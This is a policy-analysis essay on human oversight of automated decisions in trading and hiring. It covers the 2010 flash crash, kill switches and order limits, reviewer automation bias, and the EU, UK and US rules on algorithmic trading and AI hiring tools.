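Planted errors could give reviewers the experience they lack. An employer could have a panel judge invented applications, attach deliberately wrong scores to some of them, and mix them into a recruiter's normal work. Because the applicants are invented, a missed error harms nobody. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a recruiter would need to review about 400 ordinary applications to see 20 mistakes, but the employer can plant 20 in a week. If she follows half of the 20 wrong scores, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, which is still precise enough to distinguish a recruiter who catches most mistakes from one who misses most. None of the hiring experiments described here tested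 whether planted errors make reviewers more careful afterwards, and reviewers might only learn to recognise the plants.

*No Thoughts Just AI* provides only weak evidence that training makes reviewers more independent of an AI. In half of the design, participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This timed sorting exercise, often used in workplace bias training, measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to make choices that went against stereotypes. However, none of the individual comparisons was significant, and the effect depended on the status of the job, with no clear sign that it depended on the AI's advice. The test may have changed whom people preferred without making them rely less on the AI.

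Teaching people to recognise biased advice may be more useful. Wilson and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 people considered German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the recommendations once they noticed the bias. But bias is hard to notice, and people who notice it may differ in other ways from those who don't.

Dell'Acqua suggests that employers may sometimes get better decisions from a less accurate AI, or from one designed to keep people attentive. His results do not justify choosing worse software on purpose, because it improved accuracy by at most a point and made each application take about 50% longer to review. He also mentions stronger incentives, which he did not test.

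### What an hour of paid work leaves out

In all the hiring experiments described in detail here, the researchers showed the cases to the reviewers, whereas a recruiter with a ranked list may never open most applications. The experiments therefore test automation bias far better than complacency, and in this respect they probably understate the problem.

In other respects, the experiments may overstate how much reviewers over-rely on the system. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee, or explain the choice to a manager, has better reasons to be careful than a participant paid $8.65. She may also know the job well, and she can phone the applicant. The Parliament Magazine's article, though mostly critical of human oversight, notes that child-welfare workers have corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. They were doing their own jobs, with knowledge that the algorithm may have lacked.

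The systems in the experiments also made mistakes far more often than most working systems would. Dell'Acqua's weaker AI was wrong one time in four, so a recruiter could expect about eight mistakes in the main part of the task. An hour is too short to build the trust that someone may have after using a system for two years without noticing a problem.

For trading, the length of the task matters less than the rarity of failures, because a real failure can be over in minutes. Participants in Melbourne knew that they were there to trade and watched one share, while a trader may go years without a serious fault and usually has other work to do. The UK Government's *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* found that algorithms' victories over human traders in earlier laboratory markets may well have resulted from artificial features of the experiments.

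Employers could run better tests on their own hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 real applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them, while human recruiters made all the decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. The experiment didn't test whether recruiters caught mistakes, but a company could similarly hide its screening system's scores from a random half of its recruiters and compare whom the two groups interview. A trading firm could plant a fault in a simulated market during an ordinary shift, without warning the desk, and time how long traders take to notice and stop it.

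## Automatic limits, stop controls and order records in trading

A trading firm's software can block an order or shut down an algorithm without waiting for someone to notice a fault, and an exchange can halt trading altogether. These stops can help or harm a market, and both happened in the US flash crash of 6 May 2010. A five-second pause on a futures exchange seems to have helped prices recover, while stops inside individual trading firms removed buyers from a market that was already short of them.

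### A sale with no price limit

The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written jointly by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The two commissions took no position on its findings.

At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous about Greece's debts, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares. Mother Jones (2010) names the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. According to the passages of the report quoted by TraderPlanet, the contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and the sale was a hedge against losses on shares the investor already held. An algorithm carried out the sale, targeting 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time.

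A volume target usually helps a large order blend into a busy market, but volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that fast trading firms bought many of the contracts at first and then started selling too, and the extra trading made the algorithm sell faster. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, and the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If no new investors arrive but fast traders pass another 20,000 contracts back and forth among themselves, the algorithm sells 2,700 instead.

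By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had fallen 5% in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. An instruction to pause if the price fell 2% below its starting level would have interrupted the sale. The investor's hedge would then have been incomplete, but a person could have decided whether to finish it at those prices.

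Researchers disagree about how much of the crash to blame on this order. *The Flash Crash*, a set of academic slides based on detailed E-mini trading records, attributes the crash to a large but brief imbalance between long-term investors who were selling and those who were buying. According to the slides, high-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell rapidly, behaved much as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash.

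FOW's figures give some support to both accounts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold a net 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers bought 50,000. Without the algorithm's 35,000, the sellers would have sold only 45,000, slightly less than the buyers bought (though buyers might have bought less if the price had not dropped). But according to WatersTechnology, the whole sale took 20 minutes. If that is right, the algorithm sold its other 40,000 contracts in the seven minutes or so after 2:45, more than twice as fast as before, while the market was recovering. The order may well have set off the crash, but its size alone cannot explain why prices fell during the first half of the sale and rose during the second.

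### Five seconds on one exchange

At 2:45:28 CME, the exchange group that runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause was triggered by a control called stop logic, which guards against a cascade of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but CME did not execute any (IFM, 2011).

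CME's Duffy (2010) told a Senate committee that the contract reopened after the pause at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 within three minutes, a gain of 3.8%. In slides for a joint meeting with the CFTC that month, the SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery, but it had an interest in praising its own control. The control also acts only after an extreme move, when buyers may be about to return anyway. Still, the close timing makes it likely that the pause helped.

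A five-second pause is far too short for a person to find out why a market is falling. If the pause worked, it did so by letting buy orders accumulate while trading was stopped, without anyone having to diagnose the cause. But the recovery was incomplete. According to FIA, a futures industry association, CFTC staff reported that the gap between the best buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting near those prices stayed much lower than before.

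Many trading firms' own automated systems shut down as prices plunged, and staff had to check whether the prices they were receiving were real before resuming trading, according to the joint report's summary as reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Pausing was prudent for each firm, because an algorithm that trades on false prices can lose a lot of money. But when a firm that normally stands ready to buy stops trading, other traders lose a buyer. If ten such firms each offer to buy 10,000 shares and eight of them withdraw, the total on offer to sellers falls from 100,000 shares to 20,000.

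Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, adds that some firms that usually fill small investors' orders from their own holdings began sending those orders to the exchanges, where there were very few buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from those of moments earlier. Some shares traded for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas each firm's stop removed that firm's orders and left everyone else trading. CME afterwards urged regulators to require similar pauses in all share and futures markets. A pause in futures alone does little for an investor who is still trying to find a buyer for shares.

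### From the order screen to the exchange

A single order normally passes through several controls, most of which work without anyone having to notice a problem. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the 2010 release that adopted the Market Access Rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to detect the fault, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

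The table lists the usual controls in the order they would normally take effect on this algorithm. The settings are invented. The amounts are the value of the orders sent, which is much larger than the likely loss.

| Control | Value of orders sent before it acts | Does a person have to notice anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order's size and price | Never acts, because each order is for $6,000 at a normal price | No |
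| Firm-wide capital limit of $50 million | $50 million, after about 8 seconds | No |
| Message limit that disables the algorithm at 200 orders in a second | $1.2 million, after a fifth of a second | No, but somebody must switch it back on |
| Live monitoring, with an alert after 5 seconds | $30 million, and the alert stops nothing | Yes |
| Kill switch, used 2 minutes after the alert | $750 million | Yes, unless software triggers it |
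| Exchange halt | Depends on how far the price moves | No |

Size and price limits are good at catching a typing error in one large order. They are weak against many small orders, whether a faulty algorithm sends them or a trader has split up a large one. They also miss a basket whose total is too large when each order in it is within the limits, as happened at Citi's London desk. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*, a summary of recent European guidance, advises firms to check the combined pieces of an order against their limits.

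A capital limit handles this problem better because it adds up everything the firm has at risk. It must count each order as soon as the firm sends it, since a total based on reports of completed trades may lag when trading is heaviest. It must also be able to block orders, which Knight's position limit could not do.

The message limit is the quickest control in the table, but only if the firm sets it for each algorithm. A large broker may normally send several thousand orders a second, and an extra 1,000 from one algorithm might not look unusual in that total. A fault that produces ten bad orders a minute would not trigger any sensible message limit, so the firm also needs the capital limit.

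Live monitoring is the first control that depends on somebody paying attention. At Citi, alerts appeared on the screen within six seconds, but nobody had acted on them ten minutes later. Staff use the kill switch only after they notice a fault, so its use is delayed by the time they take to notice the fault and then to decide whether to use the switch.

An exchange halt protects the market more than the firm, because a faulty algorithm can continue when trading resumes unless the firm has switched it off. American exchanges introduced pauses in individual shares after the flash crash, and within months ordinary order-entry mistakes had triggered them in shares of the Washington Post Company and Progress Energy. A halt can also alert the firm that made the mistake.

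### What American and European rules require

The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. Its European counterpart, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), covers investment firms that use trading algorithms. It is better known as Regulatory Technical Standard 6, or RTS 6. Britain kept a version of RTS 6 after leaving the European Union.

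| Subject | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before trading | Block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistakes | Price limits, maximum order values and volumes, message limits, a cap on repeated executions, and market and credit risk limits |
| Testing | No specific tests for algorithms | Test before release and after substantial changes, separately from live trading; yearly stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |
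| Alerts | Surveillance staff must get reports of trades immediately | Alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Kill function | Not specifically required | Ability to cancel any or all open orders immediately |
| Staffing | Only authorised people may use the trading systems; no general standard for skills or numbers | Enough skilled staff, including risk and compliance staff with authority to challenge traders |
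| Yearly review | Documented review of the controls, and a certificate from the chief executive | Self-assessment and report by the risk function, audited internally where possible and approved by senior management |

The American rule is much less detailed, but it ended the dangerous practice of some brokers letting clients send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. According to an estimate quoted in the SEC's release, this "naked" access accounted for 38% of average daily share trading. Under the rule, brokers must have direct and exclusive control over the checks, with limited exceptions for other registered brokers, so a client's assurance that it has checked its orders is not enough.

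Neither rule specifies how large a limit should be, so a firm can have every control on the list and still set some of them too high to matter, as Citi did with its $2 billion block on single orders. This flexibility is hard to avoid, because a sensible maximum for a large bank would be far too high for a small broker. Inspectors therefore have to compare the limits with the firm's actual trading, not just confirm that they exist.

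The RTS 6 test at twice the busiest volume of the past six months may be too easy if those months were quiet. FIA reports that E-mini volume was ten times its average during the worst half-hour of the flash crash. The two multiples are not directly comparable, because an average is lower than a six-month peak, but firms could reasonably also test at volumes seen in past crashes.

The five-second deadline covers only the alert. Staff must then respond in a "timely manner" and act as soon as possible, so whether a delay of several minutes breaks the rule could be disputed. However, RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not answer to that trader to monitor live trading. Firms must also test regularly that the right people can reach one another in an emergency.

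Neither rule would clearly have stopped the sale that preceded the flash crash. The investor meant to sell $4.1 billion of futures and presumably had the money to support the position, so the order was neither a typing error nor an obvious breach of a credit limit. RTS 6 would probably have done more, because it requires firms to test that an algorithm still works effectively in stressed markets. An algorithm that sold faster as genuine buyers disappeared should have failed such a test.

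### Order records and the Consolidated Audit Trail

After a trading failure, investigators need to know which orders came first, who sent them and what happened to them at each exchange. American regulators had no single set of records for this in 2010. The SEC proposed one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, 20 days after the flash crash and adopted it in 2012.

The trail covers American listed shares and options. It records when a broker receives or creates an order and when anyone changes, cancels, routes or executes it, with identifiers that link these events across firms. An investigator can use it to follow a parent order through several brokers to hundreds of child orders on different exchanges. E-mini contracts are futures, so the trail would not have covered the seller's orders on 6 May.

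Brokers do not have to submit a day's records until 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day, and only regulators can search the combined data. Knight's failure lasted 45 minutes and Citi's lasted 14. Investigators could therefore have learned a good deal from these records about what happened at a firm like Knight, but the records could not have helped anyone stop the orders.

Even good records take time to interpret. CME's first review of one hour of trading on 6 May covered more than 3 million system messages, according to Duffy, and the joint report appeared nearly five months after the crash. Analysis at that pace can inform rule changes, but it comes too late to help decide whether to disconnect an algorithm.

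A firm's own records can be much more useful during a failure. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind every order it sends. The firm must also be able to calculate its exposure in real time and must continuously compare its records with those of any exchange or broker that supplies its own fast enough. A program that makes this comparison could flag excess trades like Knight's without waiting for a person to notice them.

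The regulation also requires firms to log the time and nature of each important software change, who made it and who approved it. The log should speed up diagnosis, since many faults follow an update. It does not have to list the machines that received the change, although such a list would have shown Knight's staff that one of their eight servers still had the old code.

### How well firms comply

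The most detailed recent evidence is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten British-regulated firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many had systems that stopped any order that breached these controls from leaving the firm's servers. The firms also started new algorithms on small trades that staff watched closely.

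Most of the weaknesses were in oversight, testing and self-assessment, not in the controls themselves. Some firms had not made clear who was responsible for a control, or had not recorded in their list of algorithms who could operate them. Some compliance staff understood the algorithms too poorly to challenge traders. Testing was unsophisticated at some firms, and those that bought algorithms relied on the seller's tests. Some firms had left whole parts of RTS 6, including the training of compliance staff, out of their self-assessments.

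These problems affect recovery time. If nobody knows who owns a limit, nobody is likely to update it, and an operator who finds a faulty algorithm during trading should not have to search for someone with permission to stop it. The FCA asked two of the ten firms for formal written assurances of improvement (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

The FCA's review covered only ten firms and drew on their self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. Reviewing firms this way can reasonably show whether controls exist, but it reveals little about how fast staff react when one fails. The published findings do not mention kill functions.

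The European review that followed Citi's crash found uneven standards. The resulting guidance, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), is more specific than RTS 6 about hard and soft blocks. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders must not get around them by splitting an order.

ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks. It suggests that traders should have to take an active step to dismiss one, such as re-entering the order details, and that several warnings in a row should alert monitoring staff. Both measures would have been useful on Citi's desk, where one click dismissed hundreds of warnings. ESMA's briefing is not binding, but *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

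### Models that change a little at a time

ESMA's briefing also covers trading models that use artificial intelligence (AI), which for now mostly come under the same rules as other algorithms. RTS 6 does not mention AI specifically, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, although the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. ESMA expects firms to cover AI models in the yearly self-assessment and to be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions.

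Its most useful warning concerns retraining. A firm must test an algorithm again after a material change, but a model that a firm retrains every week may never change much at once. Suppose each retraining makes the model's typical order 2% larger. After a year the orders are

1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8

times as large, although no single step would have seemed worth testing. The remedy is to compare the current model with the last version the firm tested, not with last week's. If the firm retests whenever orders have grown by more than 10%, it would test this model after five weeks.

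ESMA also applies the algorithmic trading rules when software chooses an order's price, quantity or timing, even if a person approves each order. This seems right given how reviewers behave in experiments. A trader who approves 300 orders an hour has twelve seconds for each one, which is barely enough to notice a misplaced decimal point and far too little to reconsider the decision.

When a firm buys an algorithm, ESMA wants the contract to let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent. This requirement should be easy to accept, because without it, how soon the firm can stop its losses depends partly on how quickly the supplier responds.

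### Limits that go out of date

A limit that suited the market when the firm set it can become too loose or too strict as trading volume changes. Say a firm caps orders in a company's shares at 100,000, a tenth of the usual daily volume. If volume later falls to 250,000 shares a day, the cap allows a single order for 40% of that. If volume instead grows tenfold, the cap will keep blocking good orders, and staff may raise it in a hurry and forget about it.

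A yearly review alone is too slow to correct unsuitable limits. If a limit becomes unsuitable at a random moment and the firm corrects it at the next annual review, it will have been wrong for six months on average. The problem is especially easy to reduce for temporary changes, because the firm can give each one an expiry date. Citi's pandemic price limit would then have lapsed unless somebody had made a case for keeping it.

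RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their risk limits as prices and liquidity change, and Deloitte adds that they should base the settings on data. The flash crash is a good reason not to automate this by tying each limit too closely to recent trading volume. The investor's algorithm followed the previous minute's volume, and a limit that did the same would have loosened as the market became more frantic. Typical volume over the past month would be a safer basis, with a fixed ceiling on the limit. If the volume data is missing, the control should block the order and show the reason.

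### Stopping an algorithm halfway

A kill switch can expose a firm to losses by stopping an algorithm partway through a hedged trade. Suppose an algorithm is buying $100 million of shares and selling futures to offset the risk. Someone stops it after it has bought all the shares but sold only $60 million of futures. The firm now has $40 million of shares unhedged, and a 1% fall in the market would cost it $400,000. If the algorithm was working properly, the stop created that risk without any benefit.

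Firms can reduce the cost of a shutdown by stopping only the part of the trading system that seems faulty. RTS 6 makes this possible by requiring firms to be able to cancel any or all of their orders and trace each one to its source. A firm could also block only the orders that increase its positions and allow those that reduce them. This works well if the position records are right, but they may be wrong during a failure, and then a full stop is safer.

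Cancelling open orders is also not always enough. A router that sends orders at the current market price may have hardly any open at any moment, because they trade almost immediately. Cancelling them would achieve little if the router kept sending new ones. The kill function in RTS 6 only cancels orders, so the separate requirement to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm is at least as important.

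Even with a good switch, staff may hesitate to use it. Whether they should depends on the odds and the stakes. Let p be the chance that the system really is faulty, r the loss per minute if it is, t the number of minutes it would take to find out, and k the cost of stopping a healthy system. Stopping immediately is the better choice on average when

p > k / (k + r × t).

A failure like Knight's costs $10 million a minute and takes 40 minutes to diagnose. If stopping the router needlessly would have cost $5 million, staff should have stopped it as soon as they thought the chance of a fault was above about 1.2%. For an algorithm that might lose $20,000 a minute, with ten minutes of diagnosis and a $50,000 cost of stopping, the threshold is 20%. Some hesitation is sensible with that algorithm, but very hard to defend in a failure like Knight's.

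The formula covers only the firm's money, but the person at the switch also worries about blame. Everyone can see what a needless stop cost and who caused it, whereas if she waits and the loss grows, she can blame the fault and share responsibility with everyone else who waited. A firm can correct this by writing down in advance what justifies a stop, such as an unexplained position above $20 million, and promising not to punish anyone who follows the rule. RTS 6 requires a policy on using the kill function and a yearly test of the emergency arrangements that include it, but doesn't specify who may use it or how quickly they should be able to do so. Timed drills would be a better way to establish that speed than a written document.

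Letting software trigger a stop control removes human hesitation, but if many firms' systems stop because the market has fallen sharply, they will all stop at about the same time, and the market will lose buyers when it most needs them. A trigger based on the firm's own behaviour, such as a mismatch between orders received and orders sent, avoids most of this problem because unrelated firms seldom develop the same fault at the same time. Firms will still want some protection against extreme prices, since those prices may be false. Their systems could trade in smaller amounts while staff check the data, and shut down completely only if the check fails.

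## Human review and audit logs in hiring

Software can stop a faulty trading algorithm because it can compare a position with a limit. It has no similar measure of how many good applicants a hiring filter has turned away, so someone has to read the rejected applications. Lawmakers in Europe and parts of the United States have responded with rules on human review, testing and records. These rules differ in how much they require of the reviewer, and review adds little except delay if the recruiter confirms every result.

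### Four conditions and how to check them

Meaningful human review requires information, time, competence and authority, and a serious lack of any one of them can make the others useless. For example, an expert recruiter with full authority will still miss most errors if she has eight seconds for each file.

A reviewer has enough information if she could decide without the system's score. She needs the application, the real requirements of the job and the rule or reason behind a rejection. The employer can test this by hiding the score and asking a colleague to decide from the same screen. If the colleague can't, the reviewer was probably relying on the score.

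Software can record how long each file stays open. The median is a better summary than the average, because one file left open over lunch can raise the average enough to hide dozens that the recruiter closed within seconds. If she spends ten seconds on each of 59 files and leaves the sixtieth open for an hour and a half, the average is about 100 seconds but the median is ten. Workload is an even simpler check. A recruiter with two hours for 200 files has an average of 36 seconds for each, regardless of company policy.

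A competent reviewer knows both the job and the kinds of mistakes the software tends to make. A training certificate is weak evidence of this knowledge. Planting applications with deliberately wrong scores is a better test, because the employer already knows which scores are wrong.

A recruiter who is formally allowed to overrule the software may not be free to do so in practice if she has to justify disagreeing with it but not agreeing, or if her manager judges her by the number of files she closes. To check, the employer can count how many of her changes managers later reverse.

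Many employers would look first at the override rate, the share of the system's decisions that a reviewer changes. On its own it is a poor measure. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right decisions that she wrongly changes. Then

override rate = ec + (1 − e)f.

An override rate alone does not show whether a reviewer is catching errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who corrects half of them and leaves everything else alone has an override rate of 1%, the same as a reviewer who changes one decision in a hundred at random. Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers. If the employer distributes files at random and one recruiter changes 6% of decisions while another changes none in 2,000, they are applying different standards, and the employer should find out why.

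### When the score is already the decision

The main European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble cites online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

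There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

An employer could try to get around the word "solely" by having a recruiter click "reject" after the software has made its choice. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor assessment of her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it had calculated it, but kept the details secret and pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions.

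The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were also concerned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the case as the first to determine the scope of this right.

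SCHUFA's defence resembles Workday's statement that customers control their own hiring, but whether the ruling covers a hiring score depends on how recruiters use the score. An employer that rejects nearly everyone marked "low" is in much the same position as the bank, unlike one that interviews a quarter of them. The question is harder when a recruiter opens the 60 best-ranked applications out of 600 and rejects the rest unread. The ranking decided the outcome for those 540 people, although some of them might have been interviewed with the same score in a quieter week. The court's reasoning seems to favour the rejected applicants, because no person considered anything else about them.

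The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects. This matters in hiring because rejected applicants seldom know what the software did. The scope of the exceptions is harder to predict. An employer with 18,000 applications may argue that automation is necessary, and the judgment does not settle how strictly to read "necessary". Consent is a doubtful basis when applicants can refuse only by giving up their chance at the job.

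### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act lists hiring systems as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, classifies tools that score or rank applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can override them. It also includes a background-check tool whose output heavily influences who advances, although human review is formally part of the process. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, notes that human involvement alone does not change the classification. This is better than a rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions, because an employer can't avoid the classification by adding a token reviewer.

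The Commission exempts tools that only organise the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. This exemption looks generous, because a tool that misreads foreign degrees could hide good applicants from every search without scoring them.

The Act divides oversight between the vendor and the employer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the vendor to supply a system whose overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, tell applicants that it is in use, and suspend it and alert the vendor and the authorities if the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk.

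These articles cover information, competence and authority, but neither mentions the time a reviewer needs. The word "support" could include time, but an employer could equally take it to mean a help desk. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a similar criticism of the law. Its abstract argues that the focus on vendors does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A vendor can warn about the bias in its manual, but the employer decides whether a recruiter handles 20 files a day or 400. Awareness of the bias is also a weak remedy, since people in experiments often followed advice they said they doubted.

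*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how an inspector could tell good oversight from bad. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart is not enough and recommends recording who reviews, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and where they take a problem. Such a record is good evidence of the reviewers' authority, but the employer also needs test results to show that they catch errors.

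Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires employers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act largely leaves open what a hiring log must contain. Its minimum list of contents applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). *Record-keeping*, from the appliedAI Institute, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

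None of these duties applies to hiring yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields affected by this change. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

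The EU attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements for checking compliance. These are fair reasons to postpone certification but weaker reasons to postpone decent human review, because employers don't need a European standard to measure how long their recruiters spend on each file.

The Act's duties will apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore install a filter in November 2027 and never have to meet these duties, as long as the design stays much the same. The amendment does not specify whether many small retrainings would together count as a significant change.

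### New York, California and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on testing and disclosure instead of human review. Since July 2023, the city has allowed employers to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

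The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not set a minimum ratio that a tool has to reach.

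An impact ratio does not measure accuracy. A program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group, and so would one that wrongly rejected half of the qualified applicants in each group. The audit also does not cover age or disability, so it would have missed the age limits alleged at iTutorGroup.

Many tools fall outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that believes its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide it is exempt, and an applicant has no practical way to check.

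In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, whereas the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). These cases were not proven violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

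The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a basic weakness of the law, because an employer that discloses nothing is the hardest to catch and its applicants do not know they have grounds to complain. The state audit also found little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the bias audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

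California's rules are more useful for reconstructing a decision. Since October 2025, regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council have required employers to keep employment records, including the inputs and outputs of automated systems, for at least four years. In a discrimination case, the quality of an employer's bias testing and its response to the results can also count as evidence, which gives employers some reason to act on bad results.

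Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). These decisions include hiring (Proskauer, *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*). According to Particle.news's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, employers will have to give notice before using a tool, explain decisions in plain language, let people correct their data, provide meaningful human review and keep records for three years.

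| Law | Human review in hiring | Records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Right to human intervention if an exception allows a solely automated decision | No fixed period, but no longer than necessary | In force |
| EU AI Act | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Automatic logs, for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Not required | Published summary of a yearly bias audit | In force |
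| California's 2025 rules | Not generally required | Four years | In force |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Meaningful human review | Three years | From 1 January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it |

The European minimum of six months for keeping logs is too short for hiring. At Services Australia, the first promotions were probably overturned about ten months after the job was advertised, and iTutorGroup settled more than three years after it rejected the applicants. An employer that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them before either dispute reached a result.

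### Can a review requirement do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. He concluded that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems by letting an agency point to its human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. The economist Johannes Walter similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

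Once a system is running, a reviewer who catches half of its errors is better than no reviewer, but Green is also concerned with the decision to use the system. Suppose that a filter wrongly rejects 4% of applicants and a reviewer halves this to 2%. Applicants are better off than they would be with a panel working without software if that panel would wrongly reject 3%, but worse off if it would wrongly reject only 1%. In the second case, the review requirement has harmed applicants if the promise of review persuaded the employer to adopt the filter. To settle the matter for a given employer, we would need to know the panel's error rate and what the employer would have done without the requirement, and few employers know even the error rate.

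Defenders of oversight can also argue that better conditions would make reviewers more effective. The experiments give this some support, but not enough for an employer to assume it. Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public review. It is reasonable to ask any employer for this evidence, since a test with planted errors takes only days. Public review suits an agency that hires thousands of people better than a firm filling five vacancies.

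Green's criticism applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR than to the AI Act. The AI Act also has requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and requires human oversight to address the risks that remain. Under Article 22, genuine human involvement can take a decision outside the article's scope, so employers have a reason to exaggerate how much there is. The SCHUFA ruling reduces that incentive but does not remove it.

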